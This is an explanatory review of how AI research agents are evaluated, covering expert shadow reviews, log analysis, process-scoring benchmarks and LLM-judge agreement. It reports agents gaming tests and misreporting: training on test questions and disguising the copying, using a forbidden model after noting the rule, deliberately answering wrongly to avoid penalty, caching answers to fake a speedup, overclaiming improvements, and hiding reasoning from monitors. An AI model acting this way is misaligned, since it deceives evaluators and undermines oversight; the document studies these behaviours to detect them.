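Two failures are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. If an agent had a chance *p* of producing an acceptable paper on any one question, it would fail twice with probability (1 − *p*)². Even an agent that succeeded half the time would fail both times in a quarter of such studies. At the usual 5% threshold, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%.

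The verdicts are more informative than this, because neither paper came close to acceptance and the reviewers explained why. Their explanations also match the logs. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same problems. That agent made an improvement by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and made no new contribution.

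A better setup might still have helped. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, reports one expert's view that software with tighter constraints could fix some of the failures. After the pilot runs, the team had asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the setup, with limited success. The team could not use Fable 5 as the researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

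The reviewers may also have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had their own answers to the questions. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that when 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from their papers, they favoured those that resembled their own ideas. In a side comment in the review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", and noted that this would not belong in a real review.

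Both reviewers are also co-authors of the study, and some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this. They also surveyed 12 collaborators in advance, whose median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so failure was expected but not certain.

But bias seems unlikely to explain the main objections. Anyone can see that six failed attempts do not prove something is impossible. Outsiders can check the Personas verdict against the agent's paper and logs, but they could not check the TabPFN verdict this way when the study appeared, because the original paper was still unpublished.

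*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement. The score is a measured gain in performance, so it does not depend on a reviewer's taste, but the test covers only one technique.

Together, these studies are good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 had trouble with open-ended AI research. They aren't enough to estimate a success rate, and they provide little evidence about other fields or newer models.

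### What expert review costs

Reading the reports takes a long time. *CompareDR* (2026) compares nine agents on 40 questions, which gives 1,440 pairs of reports. A language model scored all of them, but the accompanying study of human preferences covers only 80 pairs. Suppose each report has 6,500 words, typical of the agents in *ResearchRubrics*. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 52 minutes to read a pair. With three readers per pair, all 1,440 pairs would take more than 3,700 hours, not including time spent checking sources.

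A tenth agent would add 360 pairs to judge, which would take over 900 hours. Comparing it with only one fixed opponent would take about 100 hours, but that opponent would become outdated, like the reference reports in *DeepResearch Bench*.

Specialists are also scarce, and fewer people qualify as the required expertise rises. Hwang and colleagues collected 600 judgments when they assigned questions to annotators at random, but only 60 when they matched questions to each annotator's field. Evans invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints, and about one scientist replied for every 18 preprints. Artiles and colleagues needed thousands of comparisons, decided that expert raters on that scale were "beyond reach", and used language models for most of the comparisons.

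Shadow evaluations require the most work per verdict. They take "days on the review", according to Kirgis and colleagues, which is why the study has only two papers. They are also difficult to repeat for each new model, because once the original paper is public, as the Personas paper already is, a later agent can look up the answer. A new round needs new papers and usually new reviewers, so higher scores may reflect a better agent, an easier question or a more lenient reviewer.

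Conference peer review looks free to the developer because volunteers do the work, but they already have too much reviewing to do. Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair of the ICLR 2026 conference, told Scientific American that AI-written papers would probably "make things much worse". ICLR's main conference does not allow purely AI-written submissions.

### Impressing the reviewer

The easiest way to game peer review is to submit many papers and announce only those accepted. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that The AI Scientist, an automated research system, produced a paper that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop with a 70% acceptance rate. Its developers disclosed that they had submitted three papers. If each had a 70% chance, at least one would pass 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). The result therefore shows that the system can produce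 a paper of roughly workshop standard, but not that it usually does.

An agent might also learn to write papers that look better than they are. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and training rewards the answers it rates highly.

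The team trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer. The programming task had ten, all students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators approved more outputs after training, although the models had barely become more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, from 47% to 70% in the other, and from 30% to 48% in programming.

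The trained models invented more believable statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

This study is weak evidence about experts judging research. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or around 15 minutes of reading, so nobody could have read one properly in three minutes. For programming, the team rewarded passing the two easiest tests as a stand-in for human approval.

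More seriously, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original code had major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments, ran it again and found no support for the original claims. It is still reasonable to worry that training for approval misleads people, since it does reward persuasion, but the original percentages should not be used to estimate how badly ordinary training does this.

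More recent evidence on specialists is indirect. Artiles and colleagues had one model write up all the ideas in their study, including some built from randomly chosen concepts. The random ideas scored 3.75 for overall quality, just above the 3.68 for ideas whose concepts Gemini had selected. Fluent writing may have made weak ideas seem better than they were. But each method had only ten ideas, with one review each, so the result may also be due to chance.

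The shadow evaluations are somewhat reassuring. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honesty about its limitations but still gave it the lowest possible score, and long, heavily qualified prose irritated both reviewers. But these agents wrote badly, so we learn little from the study about how experts would judge a weak but well-written paper. Evans's finding suggests that an agent could also win approval by proposing something close to what the reviewer already believes.

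None of these studies directly tested whether presentation affects specialists' scores. Such a test would give specialists the same findings in plain and polished versions, vary the length and the confidence of the tone, and compare the scores.

### What the text leaves out

Like an LLM judge, a reviewer who gets only the paper has to trust its account of the work. Lee and colleagues point out that a paper can seem sound even when nobody ran the experiments as described. Invented references have also passed human review. NeurIPS does not expect its reviewers to verify every line.

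Even an excellent reviewer can have questions that the paper alone doesn't answer. Nguyen noticed that the main text and appendix of the TabPFN paper described different detectors, and asked which one had produced the results in a table. Answering that question required checking the agent's code.

More time helps reviewers find faults visible in the text, such as a contradiction or an overstated conclusion, but it does not help with an experiment that the agent left out. Several reviewers can correct each other's mistakes. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. The gain is smaller when reviewers share a blind spot, and they share a large one when they all read the same PDF. Some researchers ask scientists to write down in advance what a valid answer would need, which keeps a persuasive paper from shifting the standard.

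Access to the logs and code addresses the problem most directly, but it adds a lot of work. Kirgis's team spent over a hundred hours on the logs, according to its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The scarce specialists don't have to do all of this work, though. In that study, Africa and Nguyen reviewed the papers while other team members read the logs.

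## Checking how the work was done

An agent's trajectory is a far more complete record of its work than a human scientist's lab notebook is of theirs, so a checker can look up the step behind each claim, whichever route the agent took. The checker doesn't need to know the right answer, because the check compares what the agent claimed with what it did.

### Why a score is not enough

Kirgis and colleagues make a general argument for log analysis, the systematic study of what an agent received, did and produced. People who use benchmark scores to decide whether to release or buy an agent have to assume that the score reflects the agent's ability, that the ability carries over to real use, and that the agent works safely. Any of these assumptions can be false without changing the score.

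*A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) gives two examples of the first problem. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the answer on the benchmark's own page, which it came across in a web search. Another, running on DeepSeek V3, had to reproduce a paper's results. It failed to process the analysis file and answered with a value it had simply written in.

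Scores can also be too low. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents reliably solved only 1.6% of the faulty tasks on average. The logs also showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often as they did Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores.

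Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make this reading unnecessary, because nobody can foresee every shortcut. The evidence so far supports them. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small language model to do well on a given test. The instructions prohibited training on the test's questions, but the best-scoring agent, Claude Opus 4.6, was flagged 12 times for doing this across 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

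An agent's method matters even when its answer is correct, because people use a benchmark to predict how the agent will do elsewhere. An answer taken from the benchmark's own page can't be used to predict how the agent will do on questions that have no such page. The method matters even more in research, because a finding is of little use if the evidence for it does not exist.

The stronger, practical objection to log analysis is that logs are long, so a language model usually has to read them and somebody then has to check the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, analysed almost 6,400 transcripts, totalling more than 150,000 pages. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task. They recommend giving the model the full instructions that the agent had, and comparing its labels with people's on new examples.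 They also recommend deciding first what the analysis should establish, as does *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues consider log analysis necessary for a credible evaluation but do not claim that it is sufficient.

### From a log to a graph

*Open-Endedness Bench* turns this idea into scores. It never asks a language model to grade a whole run. The model does many small jobs, and ordinary code does nearly all the counting. The central rule is that prose can state a proposition, but only the result of an executed action can support or refute it. The method has four stages:

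1. **Conversion.** A program divides the log into steps. It labels each step according to whether the agent was acting on the system under study, working on its own files or submitting a result. It also writes down any task rules that are missing from the log. This is the only stage that somebody has to adapt to each benchmark.
2. **Cards.** A language model reads five steps at a time and writes short typed notes, called cards. An action card records, for example, a check of a stated expectation or a revision after contrary evidence. A proposition card records a belief, conjecture, prediction, question, untested assumption or withdrawal. Every card must quote its step, and code discards the card if the quote is not there word for word.
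3. **Juries.** Some judgments involve more than one step, such as whether an experiment tests a prediction from an hour earlier. The model answers each of these questions three times, and the majority decides.
4. **Assembly.** Code links each proposition to the actions that test it. A proposition starts as untested and becomes supported or contradicted as results come in.

In an invented example, an agent predicts that a lower learning rate will raise accuracy. It trains a model and finds that accuracy has fallen from 61% to 58%. The graph now contains the prediction, the check and a link that marks the prediction as contradicted. Only another experiment could change that mark, so the prediction stays contradicted even if the agent writes that the lower rate helped.

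The exact quotes also stop an agent from falsely claiming afterwards that it had predicted a surprising result, because code can find the step where the prediction first appeared. This only works if the surrounding software writes the log, not the agent.

Code confirms that the quoted words are in the log, but the model determines whether they express a belief or a prediction and which experiment tests them, so it can still misread a genuine quote. All three votes come from the same model, so taking the majority removes random errors but not an error the model makes every time.

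### Counting opportunities

Most of the scores use one formula:

score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered.

An opportunity is a situation that calls for a particular response. An agent has an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion when it launches an experiment, and to repair an idea or explain its failure when evidence contradicts it. A measure with no opportunities gets no score, rather than zero, and one with fewer than five does not count towards an average.

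Shi and colleagues report four scores and never combine them:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Whether the agent's beliefs rest on results it has seen, and whether it tests its assumptions |
| Experiment | Whether its checks settle something it has stated, and whether it reads and judges its results |
| Revision | How often it repairs or explains an idea that evidence has contradicted |
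| No reward hacking | Whether it avoids breaking the rules of the evaluation |

In one run, the agent made 59 checks, and 33 of them changed the status of something it had stated. It launched 62 experiments. For 30 of these, it read the result, reached a verdict and never withdrew it. The Experiment score is the average of the two shares:

(33/59 + 30/62) / 2 = (0.559 + 0.484) / 2 = 0.52.

Evidence also contradicted three of the agent's ideas, and the agent dealt with all three. The run has no Revision score because that score requires at least five such cases.

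The Experiment score is questionable in one respect, because an agent that finds a bug and withdraws the affected result loses credit for that experiment, while an agent that never notices the bug keeps it. The score measures the share of experiments that yielded something usable, but it doesn't measure how carefully the agent worked.

An agent that breaks the rules *k* times in a run gets a hacking score of 1/(1 + *k*), which is 1 for a clean run, 0.5 for one instance and 0.25 for three. If the score depended on the share of actions that were hacks, a single hack in a long run would barely change it. But each further instance in the same run lowers the score by less than the one before, so an agent's average depends on how its hacks are spread across runs. Kimi K3 hacked twice as often per run as Claude Opus 5 on the tasks where any agent hacked, yet both average 0.83, because Opus 5's four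 instances fell in four separate runs, while Kimi's eight must have fallen in three at most.

### What the scores found

The study covers 119 existing runs. In 91 of them, agents worked on *PostTrainBench* tasks. In 20 they improved chip designs, and in eight they tried to train a small language model faster than the standing record.

The most striking result is about overclaiming. The chip-design and speed-record benchmarks log the true result of each experiment, so the team could compare it with what the agent concluded. The comparison covers 460 experiments:

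| The agent's verdict | Real improvements, speed record | Real improvements, chip design |
|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict | 3% | 31% |

On the speed-record task, the agents' verdicts were far too optimistic but still informative, because a result was much more likely to be a real improvement if the agent called it one. In chip design, the verdicts were uninformative. Results that the agent did not judge were real improvements just as often as those it called improvements.

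The errors also affected later work. On the speed-record task, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on a win that was not real. An agent like this could report its final result honestly but give a false account of what produced it, and a reader of the finished paper would be unlikely to notice.

The range of 16% to 29% needs some care, however, because it comes from at most 28 of the 119 runs and from none of the *PostTrainBench* runs. It also counts a result as a real improvement only if it beats the best result of the run so far, so an agent that correctly calls a result better than its previous attempt may be counted as wrong. On the speed-record task, much of the trouble was noise. Rerunning the same configuration changed the result more than most configuration changes did, so a careful researcher would have repeated the experiment before building on it.

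Shi and colleagues also looked for habits of successful agents. On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team tried several statistics and chose the one that most clearly separated the best runs from the worst. It is also a count of actions, not one of the four scores.

The paper does not report whether agents with higher Evidence, Experiment or Revision scores do better research. It mainly tests whether these three scores stay the same when the grading is repeated. The median change was 0.04 with the same judge and 0.08 with a different one. To be useful for comparing agents, the scores must also differ between agents by more than the noise. The Revision score changed by an average of 0.16 when the same judge graded the same run again, while runs by different agents differed by 0.25.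 Evidence scores differed by 0.12 between two runs of the same agent and by 0.15 between different agents, so one run is too little to show which agent handles evidence better.

### Comparing the hacking score with another audit

The hacking score can be tested more strongly because *PostTrainBench* publishes rulings for 90 of the 91 runs on whether the agent trained on test questions or used a prohibited model. Its auditors found cheating in 11 runs, and *Open-Endedness Bench* flagged 10 of them without seeing the rulings. It missed the other because the log didn't include the script that prepared the training data.

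It also flagged many other runs:

| Test the agent trained for | Runs | Flagged by *Open-Endedness Bench* | Ruled cheating by the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (using software functions) | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| GPQA (science) | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
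| Total | 91 | 23 | 11 |

The method flagged 23 runs, and the auditors agreed that 10 of them were cheating. One HumanEval run has no ruling and may be among the other 13, so the auditors cleared either 12 or 13 of those. The method caught 91% of the runs that the auditors ruled cheating, but they agreed with fewer than half of its flags.

Some of the difference comes from the rules, because the auditors checked for only two offences. *Open-Endedness Bench* also counts repeating the same training with different random seeds and keeping the best result, or reporting a score on part of the test as if it covered the whole. Three of the four instances by GPT models involved keeping the best of repeated runs, so the auditors could not have confirmed them.

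The two methods may also have judged the same act differently. The agents' most common trick was to see which test questions their model got wrong, then write new training examples to cover them. This accounts for 22 of the 24 instances by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Rank and colleagues call this contamination. But under their auditor's instructions, agents could view the test questions but not train on them, so it is debatable whether training on new examples that only resemble the originals was prohibited.

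Other flags may be mistakes. Someone would have to read the 13 runs to find out, which would take modest effort. We would also learn more about false accusations from those runs than from the 10 matches.

In the March 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, the auditor was another language model agent, not a person. It read the code from each run, and Rank and colleagues concede that it could produce both false positives and false negatives. If the later runs were audited the same way, the 10 matches show that two language models agreed. That agreement is still some evidence, because one model read the code and the other read the log.

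### Process scores that need an answer

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score the trajectories of agents that search the web. The score for a run is

*U* = *A* × *E*^*a* × *C*^*b*,

where *A* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, *E* is efficiency, *C* is the quality of the reasoning, and the exponents *a* and *b* set their weights. Efficiency falls when the agent repeats similar searches without learning anything new. The quality of the reasoning depends on how well the cited evidence supports each claim and on how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information planted in the task.

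The formula uses the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers), so a single bad claim lowers the score more than it would with an ordinary average. Suppose a language model gives four claims a 0.95 probability of following from their sources and a fifth only 0.05. The geometric mean is 0.53, compared with an ordinary average of 0.77.

The resulting ranking differs from a ranking by correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 65.8% of the questions correctly, the most among the open models, but scored only 0.65. AgentFounder answered 60.1% correctly and scored 0.81. The published scores seem to leave out wrong answers, and so to measure how well an agent works when it succeeds rather than how often it succeeds. If AgentFounder's wrong answers counted as zero, its correct runs would need to average about 1.35 to produce a score of 0.81, but its efficiency was 0.88 and its reasoning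 quality 0.91.

A bigger problem for open research is that *A* requires a correct answer to compare with. The efficiency measure also requires one, because it counts a page as informative if its text is closer to the correct answer than anything the agent had found before. Another test requires a reference trajectory, because it measures how much of a recorded solution an agent needs as a hint before it succeeds.

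Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, compute process scores without a language model as judge. They ran seven models three times on each of 36 engineering and machine-learning tasks. A program scores the agent's work at each checkpoint, and fixed formulas turn these results into three process scores:

- **Solution framing** is high if the agent reaches a good result early.
- **Execution** is high if most checkpoints contain working, correct code, with a deduction for build errors along the way.
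- **Feedback control** is high if the agent keeps its best result and recovers from setbacks.

Agents with similar outcomes can differ on these scores. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar outcomes (0.663 and 0.652) and identical framing scores, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution (0.958 against 0.889) and Gemini scored higher on feedback control (0.920 against 0.858). However, Gemini had only about 2.5 scored checkpoints per run, compared with GPT-5.5's ten, so it had few setbacks to recover from. When setbacks occurred, Gemini earned 32% of the available credit for recovery, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5.

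A score of this kind is also affected by any faults in the program that supplies the checkpoint results. In one experiment, Gemini had to speed up the calculation of SHA-256, a standard digital fingerprint. It stored the answer during an untimed warm-up and returned it during the timed test. The score rose sharply, although the calculation was no faster. A formula based only on the scores would count this as excellent progress.

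| Method | What it needs | Who or what judges | Agents tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-Endedness Bench* | The log and the task's rules | A language model, then code that counts | Experimenting agents |
| *TRACE* | A correct answer, plus a recorded solution for the hint test | Language models and formulas | Search agents |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | A score at each checkpoint, on a scale set by an expert's solution | Formulas | Experimenting agents |

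Only *Open-Endedness Bench* needs no reference answer, reference solution or task score, which makes it the best fit for open research. However, all 12 tasks in its tests had a number to improve, and none required a written report on an open question. The same rule could apply to a deep-research agent, with opening a page in place of running an experiment, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

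### When the reasoning is missing

Claude Opus 5 has the highest Evidence score of the six models on *PostTrainBench*, 0.78, and by far the lowest Experiment score, 0.08. Shi and colleagues explain that an experiment earns credit only if the agent wrote down what the result meant, so models score low when the log omits their reasoning. Opus 5's low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean it experimented badly. It also has no Revision score for any of its 12 runs, because it wrote down too few ideas for evidence to contradict. Differences between agents on these scores partly reflect how much they write.

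A grader cannot tell from the log whether a terse agent reasoned silently or did not reason at all. The same problem arises when an agent tunes numerical settings, because its reasoning may show only in the values it picks.

Developers can ask agents to keep more records, as Li and colleagues did when they told their agents to save their work after each iteration and keep an experiment journal. This gives graders more to score, but a journal contains only what the agent chose to write, and an agent under evaluation might write it with the grader in mind. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

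Losing written reasoning matters most when judging intent. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly" because good results on physics questions would bring a penalty. Without that reasoning, a deliberately wrong answer would look like ignorance.

An agent's actions are more durable evidence than its written reasoning. In one *PostTrainBench* run, an agent noted that the rules prohibited using OpenAI's models to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after many failed attempts, it did so anyway and did not mention the rule again. A checker would find the call to OpenAI's service in the log even if the agent had written nothing. The hacking score, which uses only the agent's actions, should therefore degrade less than the other three as written reasoning becomes less reliable.

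### Cost and untested defences

Grading one run took a median of 652 calls to the judge. That is practical for a final evaluation, but using the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning would take about 6.5 million calls for 10,000 attempts. Shi and colleagues recommend the method for evaluating completed runs.

The paper also does not train an agent against the scores. The agents in the 119 runs had no information about the method, so the results don't show what an agent would do if it were trying to score well. The paper lists five ways to cheat and a defence against each. For example, an agent gains nothing by stating many trivial hypotheses, because each needs an executed action to count.

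But actions can be trivial too. An agent could predict that a file will open, open it, and get credit because the check settled a stated claim. The Revision score has a more obvious gap, since it gives credit for repairing a contradicted idea but also for merely stating a cause of the failure. An agent could learn to attach a plausible cause to every failure, and the method should ignore such empty prose. A natural test would be to train an agent on these scores and have experts judge whether its research improved.

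### Sound work with a trivial result

A process check can establish that an agent's conclusions follow from its work, but not that the work was worth doing. Suppose an agent tries 40 values of one training setting, reads every result carefully, and concludes that one value is 0.1 percentage points better on this dataset. Every claim is true and every experiment happened, but the result is trivial. A grader can't tell that from the log alone, because it depends on what other researchers already know and need.

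*Beyond Final Scores* suggests that agents can execute research reliably while very rarely producing original methods. All seven models scored between 0.88 and 0.97 on execution. But of 252 solutions, the best from each model on each task, only three qualified as novel. Another 111 combined established techniques, and 16 exploited a quirk of the evaluation. A language model sorted the solutions first and people reviewed only those it had marked as novel, so they may have missed a few.

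Honest reporting did not save the two papers in the shadow evaluations either.

A process score might discourage ambition. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, an agent lowers one part of its Evidence score if it states a conjecture before any result bears on it, and another part if a belief fails its first test. The agent could protect both parts by holding only safe beliefs. The Experiment score creates an opposing incentive, because a check earns credit only if the agent has stated something to test, but it doesn't distinguish bold ideas from obvious ones.

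An expert in the field still has to judge whether a result matters. A process check can first find experiments that never ran and conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, so the expert doesn't spend days reviewing an unsupported result.

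## Does agreement with experts show that a judge is right?

Nobody can check every verdict of an LLM judge that grades thousands of reports, so most benchmarks have people grade a sample and publish how often the judge agrees with them. Hwang and colleagues list these agreement rates for several benchmarks. On *DeepResearch Bench*, the judge agreed with the experts on 71.3% of pairs of reports, and the experts agreed with one another on 68.4%. By this measure, the judge looks at least as good as another expert.

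Critics reply that agreement proves little when the experts themselves disagree on almost a third of the pairs. It is also unclear what the agreement is meant to prove. A single figure can stand for any of four claims:

- The judge puts agents in the right order.
- The judge picks the better of two individual reports.
- The judge applies each criterion correctly.
- The score measures what matters to the people who need the report.

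A judge can satisfy some of these and fail others. For example, it might apply every criterion perfectly and still produce a misleading score because the criteria don't measure how well an answer addresses the question.

### Five experts and six agents

Hwang and colleagues tested ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer-science questions from real users. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on answer recall (the share of necessary points that the report covers), answer relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question), citation recall (the share of claims that their sources fully support), and citation precision (the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to). The final score is the average of the four.

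The team hired five annotators, four with a PhD and one with a master's degree. For each question they read reports from three agents and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of medals yields three pairwise verdicts. The team used three protocols:

| | Random questions | Questions near the annotator's field | Annotator's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 5 | 4 | 5 |
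| Pairs of reports | 600 | 60 | 75 |
| Separate ratings for the four measures | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge's agreement with annotators' preferences | 51.6% | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Kendall's tau-b for single reports | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the first protocol, two annotators read every set of reports and agreed with each other on 55.0% of the pairs.

An agreement of 51.6% is better than chance, because ties make it harder to agree by luck. If a fifth of all verdicts were ties and the rest were evenly split, two graders who guessed would agree on only 36% of pairs (0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4²). The judge also did almost as well as a second expert, though neither did well.

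How ties are counted changes these figures a lot. The judge's scores are almost never exactly equal, so the team counted small differences as ties, using a cut-off that gave the judge about as many ties as the human raters. The judge's 51.6% comes from strict counting, so the fair comparison is with the experts' strict figure of 55.0%, not the 82.9% they reach when ties get half credit.

### Ranking agents

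The benchmark's ranking of the six agents had a tau-b of 0.40 with the experts' ranking, or 0.60 on the pairs where the experts agreed with each other. These are the final rankings:

| Agent | Experts | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (shares the benchmark's name) | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA-CS2-SFT | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI's deep-research agent | 3 | 5 |
| Storm | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

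Only four of the 15 pairs of agents are in the opposite order, and three of those four involve Elicit, a commercial research assistant. Without Elicit, tau-b rises to 0.70, and to 1.00 where the experts agreed. The judge's agreement with experts on individual pairs rises from 51.6% to 58.9%, slightly above the experts' 57.0% agreement with each other.

The figure of 0.40, which includes Elicit, is the safer one to quote, although it is imprecise with only six agents. The team tried leaving Elicit out after seeing that the judge and the experts disagreed about it, and removing the largest source of disagreement always raises agreement. Somebody who used the benchmark to choose an agent could also have ended up with one that the experts ranked fifth. Leaving Elicit out could still be justified, because the team had put all reports into the same format so that style would not sway the experts.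 This may have made Elicit's reports worse, in which case the judge was right about Elicit and the experts were wrong.

The choice of agents matters even more than the treatment of Elicit:

| Agents in the comparison | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same judge looks poor in the first row and better than an expert in the last. It seems reliable for separating a good agent from a bad one, but it is worse than one more expert at choosing between the two best agents. A benchmark can therefore raise its agreement figure by including some weak agents. Hwang and colleagues repeated the analysis with other judge models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agreement stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%, so a weak choice of judge does not explain the result.

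### Picking the better report

Errors that cancel out in a ranking of agents still count here, and in the first protocol tau-b for single reports was only 0.25.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on longer texts, averaging about 9,250 tokens (roughly 7,000 English words). Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six datasets in which people supplied the reference verdicts. The texts include research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews, but also fiction and answers to closed questions. Seven models, one of them in two modes, judged the texts with no help, with a rubric, with reference material, and with both.

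The best of the 32 combinations was right 67.4% of the time on average, and the mean was 56.4%. Chen and colleagues compare these figures with 50% for random guessing. The comparison is a little harsh, because some datasets contain ties and the team counted refusals and overlong inputs as errors.

The results for research reports depend on the dataset. On reports from *DeepResearch Bench*, judges' average accuracy rose from 54.8% without a rubric to 70.8% with one, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. But on 640 new reports that kept their original tables, figures and layout, a rubric raised accuracy only from 41.8% to 47.9%. The annotators of these reports rated structure, presentation and bias, and did not check the facts thoroughly. On medical reviews, where eight annotators with training in medicine or biology compared the depth of insight, judges averaged 49.8% and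 rubrics made them worse. A rubric seems to help most when it lists the qualities that the human raters had in mind.

Many judges also gave inconsistent verdicts when Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two reports. GPT-5.2 did so on 55.6% of the medical pairs and Kimi K2.6 on 23.3%. The team averaged the results from both orders, which any evaluator can do by running the judge twice on each pair.

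*DRBench Pro*, the benchmark with about 306 criteria per task, reports more encouraging agreement with experts. Three experts rated each of 72 reports from 1 to 10, with six reports for each of 12 questions. For each question, Huang and colleagues compared the experts' ranking of the six reports with the ranking by benchmark score. The average Spearman correlation, another measure of how well two rankings match, was 0.83 for overall quality.

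However, the same verdicts gave a correlation of only 0.60 when a program simply counted the criteria each report met. The criteria form a tree that starts from the topic of the question, and about 80% of them are at the lowest level, so a count mostly measures minor details. The benchmark's own score is the geometric mean of a breadth score, which weights ten main branches equally, and a depth score, which rewards reports that follow a chain of related facts.

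So agreement with experts can change a great deal depending on how a program adds up a judge's verdicts, even when the verdicts stay the same. The 0.83 may also be somewhat inflated, because the experts rated breadth and depth along with overall quality, which could have encouraged them to think of quality in the benchmark's terms.

### Applying each criterion

The strongest evidence for LLM judges concerns single criteria. Huang and colleagues collected human verdicts on 3,695 combinations of a report and a criterion. Two annotators labelled each one independently as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a kappa of 0.84, which is high. Three judges then scored as follows on macro F1:

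| Judge | Yes/no verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

For yes/no scoring, "partially satisfied" counts as a no. The scores are well above the 0.72 to 0.76 that Sharma and colleagues found for yes/no verdicts on *ResearchRubrics*, probably mainly because each criterion in *DRBench Pro* states a particular fact from Wikipedia. The judge only has to check whether the report contains it.

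Gemini lost only 0.09 with three verdicts and DeepSeek lost 0.24, so the drop isn't just due to the lower score for guessing. The judges must also differ in what they count as "partially". Judging by the annotators' kappa, people seem able to draw this line consistently when they have written definitions and examples. The case for yes/no verdicts therefore applies to current judges, and a stronger judge might make the middle verdict usable.

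Agreement is harder to reach on criteria that call for more judgment. Hwang and colleagues found that the judge's answer-recall scores matched the overall preferences of annotators with expertise near the topic on only 25.0% of pairs. Agreement rose to 58.3% when the same annotators rated recall directly. Most of the apparent failure came from comparing a score for one quality with a preference that depends on many qualities.

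Citations had a similar problem, because the annotators and the judge had picked different claims to check. The team therefore had 15 researchers assess 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. The researchers and the judge gave the same verdict on full support in 69% of cases. When the question was whether one particular citation backed up its claim, they matched in 75%. These results are useful but clearly worse than those for stated facts.

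### Measuring what matters

A judge could apply a rubric perfectly even if the rubric rewards the wrong things. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often a judge's criteria differ from a rubric's. The benchmark has 331 sets of two to four reports on the same question, similar in length and fairly close in score. On pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the intended winner 91.9% of the time. Ranking four reports was much harder, and the best model got the order right in 60.6% of cases.

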